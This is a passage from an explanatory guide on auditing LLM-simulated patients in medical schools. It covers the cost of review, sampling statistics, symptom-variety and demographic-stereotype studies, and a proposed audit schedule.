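Tiered review saves clinicians time by having someone else read the flagged replies first. If a simulation educator spends two minutes comparing each of the 3,900 flagged replies with the approved case and passes 40% on to clinicians, the clinicians' work falls from 130 hours to 52, but total review time rises to 182 hours. Tiered review then saves money only if the educator's hourly cost is less than 60% of a clinician's.

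It also adds another place for a fault to get through. If the educator wrongly clears a fifth of the 960 flagged faults, the clinicians see 768 and stop 256 instead of 320. She might stop some of the simpler faults herself, which would make up part of the difference.

A school can also fit reviewing into work that staff already do. Ould Ismail and colleagues used their AI-written questions in an existing weekly conference, where one faculty member goes through each question with the residents, and designed the study to avoid adding to faculty time. Someone still had to read the questions beforehand. For simulated patients, the teacher could judge flagged replies in front of the class during a debriefing. This only suits replies that are safe to show students with a teacher there to explain what is wrong.

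Reviewers spend 98 of the 130 hours on false alarms, because 2,940 of the 3,900 flagged replies are sound. A filter that halved the false-alarm rate and still caught as many faults would cut the total to 81 hours.

Schools usually can't get this improvement just by moving the threshold, because a stricter threshold misses more faults. If halving the false-alarm rate also cut the filter's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, review would take 77 hours and stop 280 faults instead of 320. The school would save 53 hours but let 40 more faults through, which is about 80 minutes saved per missed fault. That is a good exchange if the course team thinks catching a fault is worth less than 80 minutes of review, but a bad one for drug doses.

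Reading only a sample of the flags is the cheapest option, and its drawbacks depend on the content. If the tool has already replaced a flagged live reply, the student never sees the original, and the review serves mainly to correct the case or the filter. Reading 390 of the 3,900 flags would take 13 hours and would probably reveal most recurring faults, but it could easily miss a rare, dangerous one.

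Feedback is different because anything the reviewer skips goes straight to a student. If Stephenson and colleagues had checked a random five of the 20 files, they would have spent 14 minutes instead of 56, but on average three of the four files with major errors would have reached students uncorrected. Sampling is therefore a poor way to save time on feedback about medicines.

Schools can divide the review work by sharing libraries of cases. Magzoub and colleagues report that sharing banks of exam questions has increased both the number and the quality of questions. If four schools each approved 10 cases at an hour per case, each would get 40 cases for 10 hours' work. Each school should still check the other 30 cases for local drug names, guidelines and ways of speaking. At 15 minutes per case, this would bring each school's total to 17.5 hours, compared with 40 hours if it reviewed every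 case itself.

The schools would first have to agree on one definition of a fault, and either run the cases on the same model or retest them. A mistake in a shared case would reach students at all four schools, so the library needs a record of who uses each case and a quick way to withdraw it.

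## Auditing what passed and the set of cases as a whole

Reviewers who see only flagged outputs learn nothing about the ones the filter passed. They also judge each item alone, so they can't see a problem that exists only across many cases, such as a collection in which every depressed patient has the same symptoms. To find these problems, a school needs to run audits on a schedule, whether or not anything has been flagged.

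### Sampling what the filter passed

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of unflagged outputs. If a share p of all unflagged outputs is faulty, a sample of n contains no faults with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if an auditor reads n outputs and finds no faults, the school can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

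In the worked example, the filter passes 56,100 of the 60,000 replies, and 240 of those are faulty (0.43%). A random sample of 500 passed replies would contain about two faulty ones on average, and 12% of such samples would contain none. An auditor who, like the physicians in Biro's simulation, catches only a third of the faulty replies she reads would find none in about half of the samples.

If an audit of 500 replies finds no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the fault rate, or about 340 faulty replies. This assumes the auditor notices every fault. If she catches only a share r of them, the limit for a sample of n replies rises to 3/(nr). With a catch rate of one-third, that is 1.8%, or about 1,000 faulty replies. At that limit, the filter would have missed more than half of all the faults even though the audit found none. The school should plant known faults in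 the audit sample to measure r.

Finding one or two faults doesn't give a precise rate either. If a perfect auditor found two faults in 500 replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%, or roughly 30 to 800 faulty replies among all those the filter passed. Even if the school knew that the filter had correctly flagged 960 faults, the filter's sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. Estimating the rate to within half its value would take about 3,600 replies, or 120 hours at two minutes each, which is nearly as long as reviewing all the flags. A sample of 500 takes about 17 hours and is better for detecting a large failure than for estimating the rate.

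Auditors should spread the sample across all the cases. Seventeen complete conversations would provide about 500 replies, but they would cover at most 17 of the 40 cases, and a mistake in one script tends to recur whenever students ask the same question. Taking 12 or 13 replies from each case covers all 40, provided the auditor also sees the conversation that led up to each reply. The school can take a second, larger sample of replies about doses, allergies and test results, but it should count those separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

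*MEDPRIV-BENCH* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs reveal private details in answers to medical questions. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each checked every generated item, and the researchers kept only those that passed both checks. Registered nurses and nursing research students then read a random 20% of the remaining items, after labelling practice examples together so that they would apply the same criteria. The finished set has 2,938 items, so 20% is about 590. Finding no faults in a sample of that size would put the fault rate below about 0.5%.

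A school should copy the procedure but not the percentage, because the audit's precision depends mostly on how many items the auditor reads. Reading 20 percent of the 56,100 unflagged replies would take 374 hours. Twenty percent of 40 cases is only eight, and if all eight were sound, as many as 11 of the 40 could still plausibly be faulty. This is another reason to have a clinician read every case.

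The same project shows why planted faults can't replace a random sample. Guan and colleagues trained a small model to detect leaked private facts and tested it on 279 answers, about half of which contained a leak inserted by GPT-5.2. It caught 98.6% of those leaks. Nursing research students then labelled 350 answers that seven LLMs had written without planted leaks, and the model caught only 90.7% of the leaks the students found. Planted faults are easier to collect, but they are more alike than real ones.

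### Patients who are too much alike

Two patients with equally severe depression can have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. *The Average Patient* tested whether simulated patients differ in this way.

One of its main instruments was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered someone over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of up to 27. Two people can both score 9 if one has three symptoms nearly every day and the other has all nine on several days. The researchers measured variety by taking two respondents with the same total and adding up the differences between their answers to each question, which gives 12 for this pair.

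The researchers had 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fill in eight questionnaires on depression, anxiety, distress, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, physical symptoms, trauma and eating disorders. Each prompt described the patient in one line that included a severity level, and each model filled in 50 forms per condition. The researchers then compared the forms with real answers from eight groups of people, including 41,714 American adults who had taken the PHQ-9. Because they compared only respondents with the same total score, the results don't depend on whether the models exaggerated how ill the patients were.

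Simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people, depending on the model and questionnaire. Among PHQ-9 forms with totals of 15 to 24, at least 99% of the simulated forms included all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of real people's forms. Real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while the models gave that answer to at most 4.5%.

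The researchers think the totals run high because a model gives each symptom the level typical of the severity in the prompt. A "moderately" depressed patient gets about 2 out of 3 on each of the nine items, which adds up to about 18, but moderate depression on the PHQ-9 means a total of 10 to 14. In the experiment, the median totals for mild, moderate and moderately severe depression were 12, 17 and 21, each in the next band up. A student who practises on "mild" patients may therefore be seeing moderate depression.

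Real people who fake an illness imitate patients' answers more closely than the models do. In a separate study that the researchers reanalysed, 39 uninjured students pretended to have had an injury that would earn them a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The 17 models, when playing an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. The groups were small, but the gap is wide.

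The pattern also appears in the study's scripted interviews, which matter more for training. Each of seven models played 80 patients, and other models rated the transcripts. When the prompt named only a severity, at least 97.5% of patients had all eight symptoms, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same totals. Nearly every simulated patient with moderate or worse depression also disclosed thoughts of being better off dead. A clinician reading any one of these transcripts would have little reason to object to it.

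Researchers who used AI-generated patients to test an automated interviewer found that patients based on a severity label had almost every symptom. A student who practised on them would almost never have to rule one out. An interviewer that reported every symptom as present would also have scored about the same on these patients as the one being tested. In patients based on real people, 18.8% of the eight symptoms were absent, so reporting every symptom as present would have been right 81% of the time, while the tested interviewer was right 96% to 98% of the time.

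The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on simulated patients to predict suicidal thoughts from the other eight answers. For totals of 15 or more on those answers, it predicted a risk of 73% to 99%, whereas 38.5% to 57.5% of real people with those totals had such thoughts. Below 10, it predicted almost no risk. Students may not learn as the model did, but one who came to expect almost no risk below 10 could stop asking mildly depressed patients about suicide.

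### How far the remedies work

The researchers tried several changes to the prompt with seven of the models. The table gives the median variety on the PHQ-9 as a percentage of the variety among real people with the same total scores.

| What the model received | Variety compared with real people |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same, plus a short biography | 23% |
| The same, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% |
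| A target total score instead of a severity | 35% |
| Counselling intake forms for 400 clients | 39% |
| Detailed descriptions of 12 patients, written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

Larger models and more reasoning didn't solve the problem either, and none of the 52 configurations exceeded 57%. Adding random noise to the answers can make them as varied as real ones, but then symptoms such as poor sleep and fatigue no longer occur together as they do in real people.

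The best remedy was to base each simulated patient on one real person's survey answers. Five models played patients using a private background that listed how often the respondent had each of the nine symptoms, and they were told never to recite it as a list. These interviews recovered half to two-thirds of the variety in the original answers. Profiles generated by a statistical model fitted to the survey worked about as well, so schools that can't use real records could use those instead.

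Some variety was still lost because the patients overstated mild symptoms. Five graduate students rated 64 of the transcripts. When the profile said a symptom occurred on "several days", they rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. The students had no clinical training, and the interviews followed a fixed script, so a medical student who asks good follow-up questions might get a more accurate picture.

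The 12 detailed descriptions most resemble a case that a school would write. Each listed four key symptoms, and for patients with moderate or worse depression, the models usually added most of the others. A case writer should therefore list the symptoms the patient does not have as well as those she has.

A school can check its cases with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each symptom. If none of the 12 depression cases has a "no" under change in appetite, students will never meet a depressed patient who eats normally. The same table would work for chest pain, with columns for sweating, breathlessness and pain in the arm, although *The Average Patient* tested only questionnaires on mental health and physical symptoms. The model can add symptoms while playing the patient, so someone should fill in the table from transcripts as well as scripts.

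### Stereotypes across a set of cases

LLMs that write patient cases also determine the race and gender of the patients with each disease. La Nación's *Los nuevos modelos de IA todavía reproducen estereotipos raciales y de género* reports that researchers at Flinders University in Australia had two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 short patient descriptions for common conditions. The researchers then checked whether the patients' race and gender matched the real distribution for each condition. o3-mini misrepresented race in 78% of the conditions and gender in 56%, while DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented race in 89% and gender in 67%. GPT-4, an older model, had misrepresented each in 67% of the conditions.

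Both newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, made too many patients Black in conditions stereotypically linked to Black people, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. The median misrepresentation for these conditions was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for GPT-4. The researchers, quoted in Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, warn that this could narrow students' ideas about who gets a disease. Both models are now old, but their results are a reason not to assume that a newer model has fixed the problem.

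A school with 40 cases can fix this easily. The course team can assign each patient's age, sex and ethnicity before the LLM writes the case, then check the spread in a single table. But this controls only the script, and a model can reintroduce stereotypes when it plays the patient.

An audit that examined the script and the performance separately found bias in both. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the audit, which was reported in a medRxiv preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers used one scenario, in which a student decides whether to offer a patient PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors in every combination to create 216 kinds of patient, then simulated 20 conversations with each kind, 4,320 in total, using fixed questions.

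Anal sex appeared in 100% of the cases about gay men, 83% of those about bisexual men and 3% of those about heterosexual men. The six factors together explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. Education alone explained about 59% of the variation in their socioeconomic status. Demographics predicted five of the nine answers the model improvised in role-plays, compared with two of the nine in control cases.

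Some of these differences exist among real patients, and Yesil gives no population figures for comparison, so we can't tell from the summary how much the model exaggerated them. The 100% figure is still hard to defend, because a student who meets only such patients could learn to judge HIV risk from a man's sexual orientation without asking about his sexual behavior. The summary also omits the model's name, and a single scenario about sexual health may show more stereotyping than one about a sprained ankle.

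The two biases can cancel out. The model gave women higher alcohol use in the scripts but played them as drinking less, so the finished conversations showed little difference. Anyone who read only the conversations would have missed both errors. If a school replaced the scripts with fair ones written by clinicians, the model would still play the women as drinking less, and that bias would now show in the conversations.

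A school can test the performance separately by changing the patient's identity. It makes six versions of one approved case that differ only in name, sex and ethnicity, and asks each version the same ten questions in 20 conversations. Software can sort the 1,200 answers so that a clinician needs to read only those that differ between versions. If the patient describes the pain as unbearable in 6 of 20 conversations when Black and in none of 20 when white, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but a split of 8 and 12 could easily be. With this many comparisons, a few will show large differences by chance, so the school should rerun those before changing the case.

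### An audit schedule

An audit result applies only to the model and filter that produced the outputs. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* gave ten models the same patient scripts and the same 1,095 questions and remarks from clinicians. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 words per reply and human actors averaged 12.9, while one Mistral model averaged 89.7. Even two models in Google's Gemini family averaged 13.2 and 41.3. Longer replies give the simulated patient more chances to contradict the case or reveal too much.

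Filters are just as sensitive to a change of model. The leak detector Guan and colleagues trained caught every leak that the readers found in answers from Gemini 3 Flash, but only 57.8% of those in answers from GPT-5-nano, which wrote the longest answers. A school that switched from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5-nano and kept the filter could not have learned from the filter that it was missing more leaks.

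The schedule below is a starting point based on these results and the arithmetic above. Its limits are judgements, not published standards, and a course team should adjust them to the stakes of its own course.

| When | What to check | What should stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Every week of term | About 42 random unflagged replies spread across the cases, with some planted faults | Too many faults over the term, or any dangerous one (limits below) |
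| Before a new model version goes live | The same fixed questions put to every case, with old and new replies side by side, then 500 fresh unflagged replies | A changed dose, allergy or test result. Students stay on the old version until someone explains it |
| When the filter or its threshold changes | Stored replies with known faults, and a sample of replies that the old filter flagged and the new one passes | A dangerous fault that the old filter flagged and the new one misses |
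| When cases are added or edited | The tables of symptoms and demographics, and identity swaps for the new cases | A clinical fact that changes with the patient's identity. The school withdraws that case |
| Once a year | Everything above, with at least one clinician from outside the course | Missing transcripts, or no record of who approved a case |

Forty-two replies a week come to about 500 over a 12-week term and take less than an hour and a half each week. The clinicians who approved the cases shouldn't do the audit, since they would tend to overlook the same things again. The count restarts when the model changes, so the school's contract should require the vendor to announce new versions in advance.

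The school should close a case as soon as it finds a dangerous fault, such as a daily methotrexate dose, even if every other reply in the case is sound. It then searches that case's transcripts to find the students it has to tell about the fault. If the school finds a second dangerous fault in a different case during the same term, the likely cause is the model or the filter, and the school should close the whole tool until it finds out which.

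For ordinary faults, the team needs a limit that allows for chance. Suppose the team will tolerate a 1% fault rate among unflagged replies. At that rate, a sample of 500 would contain five faults on average and ten or more only about 3% of the time, so the tenth fault is a reasonable point to close the tool. If the true rate were 3%, an auditor who caught every fault would find at least ten about 93% of the time.

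At that 3% rate, an auditor who catches a third of the faults would find only about five, and the tool would usually stay open. The team should lower the limit to match her results on the planted faults, in this case to five. She would still miss the problem in more than four audits out of ten, so a school with a weak auditor also needs a larger sample.
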